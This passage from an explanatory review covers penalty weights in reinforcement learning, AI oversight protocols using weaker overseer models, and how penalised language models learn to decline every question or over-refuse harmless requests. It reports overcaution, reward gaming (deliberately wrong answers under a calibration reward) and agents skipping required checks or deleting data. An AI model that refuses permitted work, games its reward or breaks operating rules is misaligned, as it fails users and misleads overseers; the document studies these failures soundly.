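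3. The agent spends a million steps learning how well it could achieve that goal from different situations.
4. It then trains on the real task for 3.9 million steps, while λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares this agent with one trained with the same algorithm, PPO, but without a penalty. The last column describes an agent with the simple penalty on changed cells.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects | Changed-cell penalty |
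|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% of PPO's | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Create patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Create patterns amid random growth | 111% of PPO's | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

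AUP reduced side effects in every task and lowered the reward in only one. The simple penalty did better on side effects in tasks where only the agent caused changes, but it failed when cells grew on their own.

The size of AUP's benefit is uncertain. AUP had 28% of PPO's side effects in the table, but just over half in a separate set of runs on the easy task with the same settings, where it earned 98% of PPO's reward. Results varied with the randomly generated levels, and the researchers tested agents on the same levels used for training. They were surprised that using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one.

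### How sensitive the results are to the weight

Turner and colleagues tried final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on the easy task. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at 1 and 5, so the useful range ended at no more than ten times the default weight. A motionless agent has a perfect side-effect score, so a designer who chose λ by that score alone would choose a weight at which the agent does no work.

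The experiment doesn't show whether stillness was the best policy at those weights. Turner and colleagues warn that if λ is too large, the agent has no time to adapt and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. That would be a training failure, and they raised λ gradually to prevent it, as Hwangbo and colleagues did with their walking robot.

Starting with a low λ and raising it is the reverse of starting high and lowering it. The agent learns the task first, under a light penalty, and does damage while it learns. That damage is acceptable in a simulator, but not from the powerful AI that Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind.

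*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) tests another penalty on SafeLife. It trains a second agent only to avoid side effects and penalizes the main agent for choosing different actions from it. The results again depended strongly on the penalty's weight, and agents with few side effects often did nothing significant. The second agent was not rewarded for useful work, so a heavy penalty for differing from it could easily make the main agent inactive.

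A penalty can also reduce useful work without stopping it. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could grant each other favours, some of which risked harming an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut harm in these risky cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier changes seemed more promising, because agents could keep helping and choose safer ways to help.

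### A weight that changes while the agent works

Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the penalty weight λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be, while Li and colleagues call theirs a risk-aversion factor. A designer can't get a specific value for the weight from either description. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ can also be the Lagrange multiplier of an implied limit on side effects, so choosing a limit determines the weight.

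Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the designer choose a limit on how often the agent causes a violation, such as an unsafe change to a program. Their method controls an agent that is already in use and doesn't retrain it. At each step the agent proposes several actions and rates them. One of them is a fallback, such as handing the decision to a person. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also rate each action. The method then picks the action with the highest value of:

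agent's rating − λ × total difference from the fallback in the overseers' ratings

This is AUP's penalty with the overseers' ratings in place of the auxiliary goals. After each action, the method updates the weight with much the same rule as the factory's multiplier:

new λ = λ + η × (violation − α)

Violation is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, α is the target violation rate, and η is again the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, each violation raises λ by 0.095 and each step without one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen clean steps cancel out one violation, so λ stays level when one step in twenty is a violation.

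Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the violation rate. Above the inaction threshold λ*, the method always picks the fallback. They assume that the fallback never causes a violation, so λ must then fall. Since λ can't keep rising, violations can't exceed the target for long. After T steps:

violation rate ≤ α + ((λ* − starting λ) / η + 1) / T

If λ* is 1, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1, the rate could be up to 11 percentage points above the target after 100 steps, but only 1.1 points after 1,000. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

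The proof assumes that the method learns of every violation, although learning of them after a limited delay only adds to the early excess. The overseers must also rate every other action differently from the fallback. If they rated a harmful action the same as the fallback, its penalty would be zero and no weight could prevent it.

### Whether inaction could meet the target

An agent that always took the fallback would satisfy the guarantee, because it would cause no violations. The proof depends on this, and it does not show that the agent will do useful work.

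The agent is unlikely to stay inactive permanently, because λ falls while the agent takes the fallback, as it did when the factory was closed. But the agent can still spend much of its time on the fallback. In one coding test where the fallback was to defer, the method deferred in about 66% of cases with a 5% target and about 21% with a 20% target.

In the main coding test, which had 300 problems and many deliberately unsafe solutions, the fallback was a quick attempt at the problem.

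| Method | Unsafe solutions used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at every target it added more unsafe solutions than solved problems compared with always using the fallback. At the 5% target, for example, it solved 2.3 percentage points more problems but used unsafe solutions in 5 percentage points more cases. An owner who considers an unsafe solution at least as bad as an unsolved problem would do better with the fallback. The trade-off might look better if fewer solutions were deliberately unsafe.

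The method also tends to push the violation rate up to the permitted limit. If the agent causes fewer violations than the target allows, λ falls until the agent causes more or the penalty disappears. A designer who sets a target of 5% should therefore expect a rate near 5%, even if slightly more caution would have reduced it to 1% with little loss of reward.

Results were better in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure in which players can lie, steal or betray others to get ahead. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and the average reward was 55.5, about the same as the 54.0 with no penalty. Always choosing the fallback earned 35.0. In a second game, *Pendragon Rising*, the same target cut violations from 30% to 12% but reduced the reward from 435 to 343. In both games, an AI model identified the violations and the fallback was the action with the fewest, so the fallback's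 violation rate is zero by definition.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method, which changes the penalty weight, with a fixed weight in a grid world where wildlife is common in summer and scarce in winter. Both agents had almost the same violation rate, about 23%, but the agent with the changing weight earned a reward of 70 and the one with the fixed weight earned 62. In a shorter winter run, the fixed-weight agent once waited for 33 steps in a row and visited only 19 squares, while the other agent visited 36.

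The changing weight didn't clearly reduce total harm. In the summer run it cut harm from 88 to 61, but in winter it raised harm from 19 to 55. Entering any square with wildlife counted as a violation, however much wildlife was there, so the update rule treated small and large harms alike. Overman and Bayati accept that a limit on the long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

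### Limiting impact instead

The target rate works like the factory's emissions budget, but the factory's limit applied to an average over many runs, while Overman and Bayati's guarantee covers each run once it is long enough. But unlike a general impact penalty, their method needs someone to define and detect violations.

A designer could instead set a limit on the general measure of impact, which can work even when no penalty weight does. In the earlier example, the useful plan had an impact of 8 and the dangerous plan an impact of 10, and the AI went straight from doing nothing to the dangerous plan as λ fell. With a limit of 9, it would choose the useful plan.

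A limit also doesn't depend on how many points the task is worth. At λ = 2, the workshop robot goes the long way round. If the designer multiplied the task reward by ten and left λ unchanged, knocking over the paint would score 8.8 and taking the long way 5.8. A limit of 0.3 on the scaled penalty would rule out knocking over the paint in both cases.

The designer still has to find the right number. A limit of 0.05 would keep the robot idle, and a limit of 0.7 would let it knock over the paint. If the measure gives useful and dangerous plans the same impact, a limit can't separate them either. And within the limit, the agent has no reason to reduce its impact. With a limit of 9, it would choose a plan with an impact of 8.9 over one with an impact of 2 for the slightest gain in reward. Even a small penalty could prevent that choice.

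## Language models penalised for wrong or harmful answers

A language model that declines every question never gives a wrong or harmful answer. Declining is the model's null action, and if a developer only deducts points for bad answers, no policy scores higher than always declining.

### Scoring a wrong answer below "I don't know"

Language models often state invented facts with confidence, an error known as hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues partly blame the way developers grade models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

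They propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is:

q − λ(1 − q)

This is positive exactly when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82.

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − 4.5 × 0.4 = −1.2 | Decline |
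| 90% | 0.9 − 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 | Answer |

A designer who wants answers only above a confidence of t can set the penalty λ to t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to include the threshold, since a model can't choose well when to answer unless it is given the penalty for a mistake.

Each question has its own inaction threshold, q/(1 − q), which is 1.5 for the 60% question and 9 for the 90% question. At λ = 4.5, the best policy therefore declines the 60% question and answers the 90% question. If a trained model declines both, training has failed to find the best policy.

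### How a model can learn to decline everything

Kalai and colleagues proposed the rule for tests, but other researchers have used it as a training reward. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under three conditions, this training makes a model drift toward declining every question, including those it can answer.

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right on four fifths of the training questions and a 90% chance on the rest. Answering everything then loses an average of 0.87 points per question, which meets the first condition. Most models start by answering nearly everything, so training initially pushes them to answer less.

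The second condition is that questions share parameters. If the model had separate parameters for each question, it would learn to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. With shared parameters, a change that makes it decline hard questions also makes it decline easy ones. The model could learn to tell them apart, but in the theory it does so very slowly because the signal that separates them has a limited range.

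The third condition is that declining is a separate action during training. A declined question scores 0 whether or not the model would have been right. As the model answers less, it has fewer chances to earn points on easy questions and learn that answering them pays. If p is the probability of answering, the push from the reward is:

p(1 − p) × expected score for answering

This push fades as p approaches zero, even for a question the model would almost certainly get right. In the models Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of the three conditions prevents the collapse.

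### Why the tie to the original model doesn't help

Developers usually also penalise a model for drifting too far from its original version. They measure the drift with the *KL divergence*, which grows as the two versions' probabilities move apart. For the choice between answering and declining, the pull back toward the original is:

β × p(1 − p) × (v₀ − v)

Here β is the weight on the KL penalty, v is ln(p/(1 − p)), and v₀ is the value of v in the original model. The pull contains the same factor, p(1 − p), as the push from the reward, so both shrink toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The table continues the example, assuming β is 0.01, the original model answers 88% of questions, and p is the same for every question.

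| Probability of answering | Average score | Push toward declining | Pull toward the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | −0.77 | 0.092 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.44 | 0.22 | 0.0050 |
| 1% | −0.0087 | 0.0086 | 0.00065 |
| 0.01% | −0.000087 | 0.000087 | 0.000011 |

The pull is weaker than the push in every row. In one of Che and colleagues' calculations, which uses the same β, the two balance only when the model answers about one in every ten trillion questions.

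The KL penalty for declining every question is also small. Here it is 0.01 × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points, while the average score rises by 0.77. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would make the penalty grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero, but standard training doesn't do this.

As the model stops answering questions, it makes fewer penalised mistakes and its average score rises toward zero. The best policy, which answers only the easy questions, averages 0.09. A developer who tracks only the reward would see it level off near the best possible score, as if training had succeeded. Tracking the share of questions answered would show that the model had stopped answering.

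### Tests on two language models

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using short factual questions and a λ of 4.5. Four fifths of the training questions were hard ones that the model got right 15% to 35% of the time. It got the others right at least 90% of the time.

In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering a set of 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer them, the model still got 94% to 97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge.

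A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median for the easy questions stayed at 1.000, which shows that the hard questions had caused the collapse. By the end of the main runs, the measured push from the reward was zero and the pull from the KL penalty was almost zero.

A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps, although it had started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could answer. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, then recovered. At the end, its median probability of answering an easy question was 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it still declined many of them. This single run shows that recovery is possible, but not how likely it is.

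### When the size of the penalty stops mattering

A common training method, GRPO, can also change the rule itself. It has the model attempt each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a step called *group normalisation*.

Suppose the model declines 15 times out of 16 and answers once. After normalisation, a correct answer counts as +3.87 and a wrong one as −3.87, whether λ is 1, 4.5 or 9. Because these weights are equal in size, the threshold for answering becomes 1/2 instead of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 4.5, the model should decline a question it gets right 60% of the time, but this training pushes it to answer.

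The effect is strongest when a group rarely contains more than one answer. If the model answers more often, λ starts to matter again and pushes it back toward declining. For questions with a chance of success between 50% and 82%, the answer rate therefore settles at a level that depends on the group size, on the order of one in 16 in this example. The group size thus largely determines the model's caution, which the designer meant to set with λ.

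Che and colleagues did not use group normalisation in the tests on the two Qwen models, so it can't have caused those collapses. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) did use it in *KARL*, with a λ of 1. They noticed that early in training, groups containing only wrong answers and refusals were much more common than groups containing both a refusal and a correct answer. In the first kind of group, refusing always scores better than answering. In one run with small batches, the model soon refused everything. Every attempt then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

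Their main results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model show a milder version. The last column applies the λ = 1 rule to 100 questions.

| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| +1, 0, −1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | **6.8** |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

Training with the rule made the Qwen model lose about half of its correct answers. Gao and colleagues consider this too cautious, but under the rule's own scoring, the model did better than one trained with their method. Whether it was too cautious therefore depends on how bad a wrong answer is. On a Llama model, their method scored higher, 26.0 to 23.4.

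The method penalises declining as heavily as a wrong answer if any attempt in the group was right, and rewards declining if none was. Early training also mixes in plain right-or-wrong scoring, so that the model learns what it can answer before it learns to decline. One drawback is that a single lucky guess counts as knowledge. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, 16 attempts will include a correct answer about 81% of the time, and the reward will then discourage it from declining.

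For models that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a larger reward for declining a question when an earlier version of the model was less likely to answer it correctly. It then adjusts that reward if the overall refusal rate drifts from what the model's ability would suggest.

Some studies have avoided collapse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found, across several models and datasets, that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Che and colleagues point out that other successful studies used λ = 1, where normalisation doesn't move the threshold. They add that those studies may also have used questions easy enough that answering everything didn't lose points.

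### Always answer, and decide later what to show

Che and colleagues' repair removes declining from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, and on average it is smallest when c equals the true chance of being right. For a 90% question, reporting 0.9 costs an average of 0.09 points, reporting 1 costs 0.10 and reporting 0.5 costs 0.25.

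Without the first term, the model could score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. On a question it gets right 30% of the time, it loses 0.21 points on average if it honestly reports a confidence of 0.3, but loses none if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Any α above 1 removes this incentive.

After training, the developer shows an answer only if c exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The penalty for mistakes, λ, applies only at this stage, so a hospital and a quiz app could use the same model with different thresholds. Because the model never stops answering during training, it keeps getting feedback on every question.

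With α = 2, the share of easy questions on which the model's confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80% for the smaller model and reached 98% for the larger one. Accuracy also rose, from 43% to 69% in the smaller model. An added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the tests don't show whether the repair would work if the model stated its confidence in words.

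### How far the theory applies

The proof covers simplified models. One version lets the text of answers change during training, but it requires separate parameters for answers and refusals. An ordinary transformer, the usual design for language models, uses the same parameters for both, so the proof does not cover it.

The two Qwen models collapsed even though they were ordinary transformers. However, the researchers had restricted the first word to a choice between answering and refusing, so they did not test free-form refusals. They also chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points, and both models came from the same family.

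That condition may be common, though. When the factual test AA-Omniscience launched in 2025 with a λ of 1, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Assuming that a model declines whenever its confidence is below some fixed level, Che and colleagues take a negative score as a sign that training on the rule would initially push the model toward not answering.

Released models have not generally stopped answering questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

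### Refusing harmful requests

A penalty for harmful answers can also make a model evasive. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that an earlier Anthropic assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The people rating its replies had preferred evasive ones when a request was harmful, and the model learned from those ratings.

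Anthropic then tried to train an assistant that would still refuse unethical requests but engage with the user and explain why. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes a later model whose training signal included no helpfulness data. The model became somewhat evasive after about 250 steps, while a version with helpfulness data did not. The helpfulness data acted as a service term, like the penalties for cold rooms and uncharged cars.

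Until 2025, OpenAI trained models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. Their responses therefore depended heavily on how a request was worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one and flatly refused the other, which sounded more suspicious.

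Their replacement, *safe-completion* training, judges the reply instead of the request:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. A reply can earn helpfulness points by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safer alternatives. Some invented scores for a risky request show the effect:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
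| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General guidance and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | **0.6** |

A bare refusal scores poorly even though it is safe, so a model can no longer easily earn a high reward by refusing everything. The multiplication also keeps a dangerous reply from scoring below zero, much as the policy cost in the climate simulation couldn't make a positive reward negative.

The formula still allows some harm in exchange for helpfulness. A reply that slightly breaks the safety policy, scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, would receive a reward of 0.72, more than the safe guidance would. The developer is responsible for grading safety strictly enough to prevent this.

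Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They judged the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. In automatic grading, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe replies to malicious requests about illicit activity, though the researchers think these were probably less severe.

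GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, also did better than o3. On biology requests with a risk of serious misuse, 14.7% of its unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new reward.

### Measuring over-refusal

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Researchers therefore also measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. It also describes two earlier tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, which use harmless requests that contain alarming words. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example.

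*RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 141 biology prompts and a separate set of 15 that a well-designed model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Without the second set, a model that helps with anything would look better than one that refuses selectively.

Safety training still often increases over-refusal. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested several methods on 500 harmless requests. One method, R2D, made models much better at refusing harmful requests, but often made them refuse many more harmless ones too. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

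Testing a model alone can miss refusals that come from other parts of the system. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. The public version, Fable 5.1, uses the same model but adds classifiers, separate programs that block risky exchanges. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin.

According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions when it tested the earlier Fable 5. Another independent tester, Artificial Analysis, found that the system handed about 8% of its tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The second set measures how much work Fable 5 did itself, but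 a developer who trained for that score would have no reason to preserve even justified refusals.

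## Language-model agents penalised for forbidden actions

An agent that phones a bank for a customer might get the right result but skip the bank's identity check, call outside business hours, or keep ringing someone who has asked it to stop. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) proposes rewarding success while deducting points for each forbidden action. Live calls are too costly to repeat thousands of times, so the paper tests the idea on simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, shell commands, mathematical proofs and software repair.

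Developers often train such agents on the outcome alone, with 1 point for success and 0 for failure. Two calls that end in a refund then earn 1 point each, even if only one passed the identity check. If skipping the check makes a refund more likely, training favours skipping it. In the simulated tasks, agents trained on the outcome alone succeeded but broke rules in nearly every episode.

### Attaching the penalty to the action

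Li and Shi add a *rule engine*, an ordinary program that examines each action and the situation just before it. If the agent deletes a database or repeats a request straight after a refusal, the program deducts λ points. If the agent does something a rule requires, such as reading a file before changing it, the program adds β points. Training applies these points to the text of the command that triggered them, so a penalty mainly makes that command less likely in that situation. The outcome reward still applies to the whole attempt.

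The method relies on forbidden actions being easier to detect than progress. For example, a call log shows that the agent phoned at 3 a.m., but not whether the conversation is moving towards a refund.

### When every attempt fails

Training again uses GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing from that group.

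Penalties and credits change this. If an attempt's path score is the total of its penalties and credits, and w is the weight on that score, the spread of rewards within a group is:

variance of reward = variance of outcome + w² × variance of path score + 2w × covariance of outcome and path score

When every attempt fails, the first and last terms are zero, so the model learns only from the path score. In the hypothetical example below, an agent makes four calls that all fail. Each violation subtracts 1 point, and the last column adds 1 point for passing the identity check.

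| Call | Violations | Score relative to average, penalty only | Score relative to average, with credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangs up at once | 0 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Passes the identity check, then gets nowhere | 0 | +0.75 | **+1.5** |
| Skips the check | 1 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Skips the check and repeats a refused request | 2 | −1.25 | −1.5 |

With the penalty alone, hanging up scores as well as an honest attempt that breaks no rule. Over many calls it scores better, because honest attempts sometimes break a rule and hanging up never does. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*, and it resembles the way a language model can learn to decline every question. An outcome reward may make a successful call the best policy, but it can't steer the agent towards that policy until some call succeeds. The credit can steer the agent before then, because it rewards an honest attempt more than hanging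 up.

When every call succeeds, the model again learns only from the path score. The penalty is much safer in this case because it favours the cleaner calls, and an agent that hung up would lose the point for success.

### A penalty with nothing to offset it

Li and Shi tested the trap by training a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They compared five training signals and ran each three times.

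| Signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Credit for any valid step | Kept proving theorems in every run |
| Credit for progress | Kept proving theorems in every run |
| Credit for progress, but only if the proof succeeds | Kept proving theorems in every run, most consistently |
| Penalty for errors, plus credit | Collapsed in two runs, reached 100% success in one |
| Penalty for errors only | Fell to about zero success in every run |

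With the penalty alone, inaction is the best policy, as it was for the robot vacuum with no reward for dust.

The experiment provides less evidence about the remedy. None of the five signals combined only the penalty and a reward for finished proofs, so the results don't show whether an outcome reward would have been enough. A failed proof step is also quite different from a forbidden action. Errors are a normal part of looking for a proof, so penalising them discouraged the work itself, whereas a penalty for deleting databases doesn't discourage most useful work.

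### Fewer violations and more commands

TerminalBench is a more realistic test, in which an agent runs real shell commands inside an isolated computer system. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with a penalty for destructive commands and five times without it.

| | With penalty | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
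| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

A careful agent and an idle one can both have few violations, but the careful one also takes productive actions. Productive actions roughly tripled, while violations fell from almost one per productive action to about one for every twenty.

A high count of productive actions shows that an agent is not idle, but those actions may still achieve nothing. In the software-repair experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with penalties and credits made 6.5 productive actions per episode in one run and 11.4 in another, compared with about 1.5 under the outcome reward alone. It still fixed essentially no bugs. Li and Shi point out that the credits rewarded running tests and editing files, so part of the increase came directly from the reward design.

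The gap between 9.7% and 12.2% is within the variation between runs, but a penalty can't reduce success much when success on TerminalBench is already near zero. A more capable agent might need to delete files to finish some tasks, and a penalty could make it give up on them. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test a highly capable model.

The results on their simulated tasks are more encouraging. Success stayed high, almost every episode was free of violations, and the agents took about as many actions as before. However, in those tasks an agent could follow the rules and still complete the task.

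### Four rules for designing the penalty

Li and Shi advise penalising specific bad actions but never a lack of progress. If an agent loses a point for each unproductive step, it can avoid the penalty by taking no steps. They argue for this rule but do not test it directly, though penalising every step did make training worse on a set of file-handling tasks. Their summary of the rule, to penalise commission and never omission, is too broad. The power-supply reward penalises an omission, unserved demand, and this discourages inaction because an idle generator is penalised too.

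They also advise keeping the outcome reward as the main reason to act. The proof experiment partly supports this, since the penalty failed on its own. But in a simulated airline customer-service task, general rules such as confirming before a risky action led the model to stop taking risky actions within a few training rounds. If the outcome reward was still in place, as the method requires, it didn't prevent this.

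The airline result also conflicts with the recommendation to penalise violations that don't affect the outcome, because breaking the general rules didn't affect it. Rules more closely tied to the task, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided the collapse. Those runs also phased out the penalties and credits early, so the choice of rules may not fully explain the difference. A program can check whether a booking change is allowed but not whether the customer wanted it. Even without the collapse, rules based on the airline's policies raised the average reward only from 0.10 to 0.35, while the outcome reward alone raised it from 0.09 to 0.50.

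Each penalty should come with a credit for the right action. On the file-handling tasks, removing the credit left more groups without a learning signal and lowered the final success rate. Runs with a credit can still collapse, as did two of the three proof runs that combined it with a penalty.

Credits can also distort behaviour. Agents that kept earning them for too long drifted toward long, overly careful episodes. Potential-based shaping, a kind of bonus that can't change which policy is best, would avoid this distortion. Li and Shi address it by phasing out the penalties and credits once the agent reliably follows the rules, but shortcuts could become worthwhile again if training on the outcome continued after the phase-out. The designers of walking robots, by contrast, raised penalties as training went on.

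Designers should also make sure that the agent can discover the right action and can't game the check. In one task, an agent could write to a protected file only after reading an access list and requesting permission. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The agent never tried reading the list, so every method based only on rewards ended with zero success. A single demonstration raised success on new examples to 100%.

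To test whether a model could replace the rule engine, Li and Shi had the agent's own model judge its actions in a customer-service task. The model caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false alarms. With the model as judge, the agent averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed a task. With the rule engine, it averaged 0.38 violations and had a success rate of 0.33. The standard deviation of that success rate was 0.47, which one perfect run and two complete failures would produce, so success was unreliable with the rule engine too. Li and Shi blame the false alarms for the model's failure as a judge, so the experiment is better evidence that penalties need to be accurate than that agents will fool an inaccurate judge.

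### Small penalties that add up

Several small penalties can combine into a large one. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a language model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. A post typically earned 0.1 to 0.8 points for resembling successful past posts.

In Krishnan and Evans's first run, after about 100 training steps, the model began to write the same bare headline and link in all eight attempts at an article. Because all eight earned the same reward, the model kept writing them this way. Krishnan and Evans added a penalty for similar posts. The model then started repeating phrases within a post, so they penalised that too. As the penalties accumulated, the model began to output its own instructions instead of a post.

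| Penalty | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Copying the prompt | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Posts too similar to each other | 0.1 |
| Repetition within a post | 0.15 to 0.2 |
| Suspicious patterns | 0.2 |
| Empty post | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.85 to 1.0 |

Krishnan and Evans give inconsistent figures for the maximum total penalty. They first say it was originally 0.85 points, then say they cut it from 2.8 to 0.85, and their recommended settings cap it at 0.65. The original maximum was probably 2.8, because a cut from 2.8 to 0.85 is about 70%, which fits their statement that they reduced penalties by 60% to 75%.

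The size of the maximum total penalty strongly affects whether copying the instructions scores higher than writing a real post. Suppose copying loses 0.3 points, while a real post gains 0.5 but sometimes incurs the maximum penalty. If the maximum is 2.8, copying scores higher on average when more than 29% of real posts incur it. If the maximum is 0.85, that threshold rises to 94%.

The penalty for empty posts discouraged the model from writing nothing, but the model copied the instructions instead. This served as a null action because it required no real attempt at the task.

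Krishnan and Evans recommend keeping the maximum total penalty below half of a typical positive reward. With rewards of up to 0.8, that limit would be at most 0.4 points, and their own limits of 0.85 and 0.65 both exceed it. A fixed ratio is only a rough guide, because the best policy also depends on how often good posts incur the penalties. It is unclear how much the smaller penalties helped, because Krishnan and Evans also reworded the instructions.

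### Putting the rules before the reward

A designer can avoid choosing penalty weights by ranking the rules strictly above the reward. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, tested this on simulated taxis in small grid worlds, not on language models. The agent learns to estimate each action's future violations and future reward separately. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

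In one example, a taxi can earn 100 points by stopping on the road for a passenger, but this breaks a parking rule. Driving to a nearby parking spot at the legal speed earns 60 points and breaks no rule, so the taxi does that. If the designer instead subtracted a penalty λ for breaking the rule, the taxi would stop on the road whenever λ was below 40. Alcaraz objects to penalties because a large enough reward can always outweigh them.

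Strict priority makes the agent do nothing whenever every other option involves a violation. If the taxi had no legal way to reach the passenger, it would stay parked whether the fare was worth 100 points or a million. An agent with accurate estimates would also never make a phone call if every call had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a rule and staying silent had none.

Sometimes the designer wants the agent not to act. In another of Alcaraz's examples, an energy system can reach its goal only by breaking a purchasing rule or deliberately creating an exception to it. Alcaraz counts leaving the goal unmet as the correct behaviour.

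When every option breaks a rule, the agent chooses the one with the fewest expected violations, and if options tie, the one with the highest reward. A designer can therefore discourage inaction by making it a rule to provide the service. If the taxi had a duty to collect waiting passengers, staying parked and stopping on the road would each break one rule, and the agent would choose whichever had the higher reward.

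The ordering didn't stop the taxis from working in Alcaraz's tests, where they could always reach a passenger legally. In one grid world, the trained taxi scored 77 out of a possible 79 without a violation. In another, where waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, the taxi waited until evening, when an exception let it exceed the speed limit.

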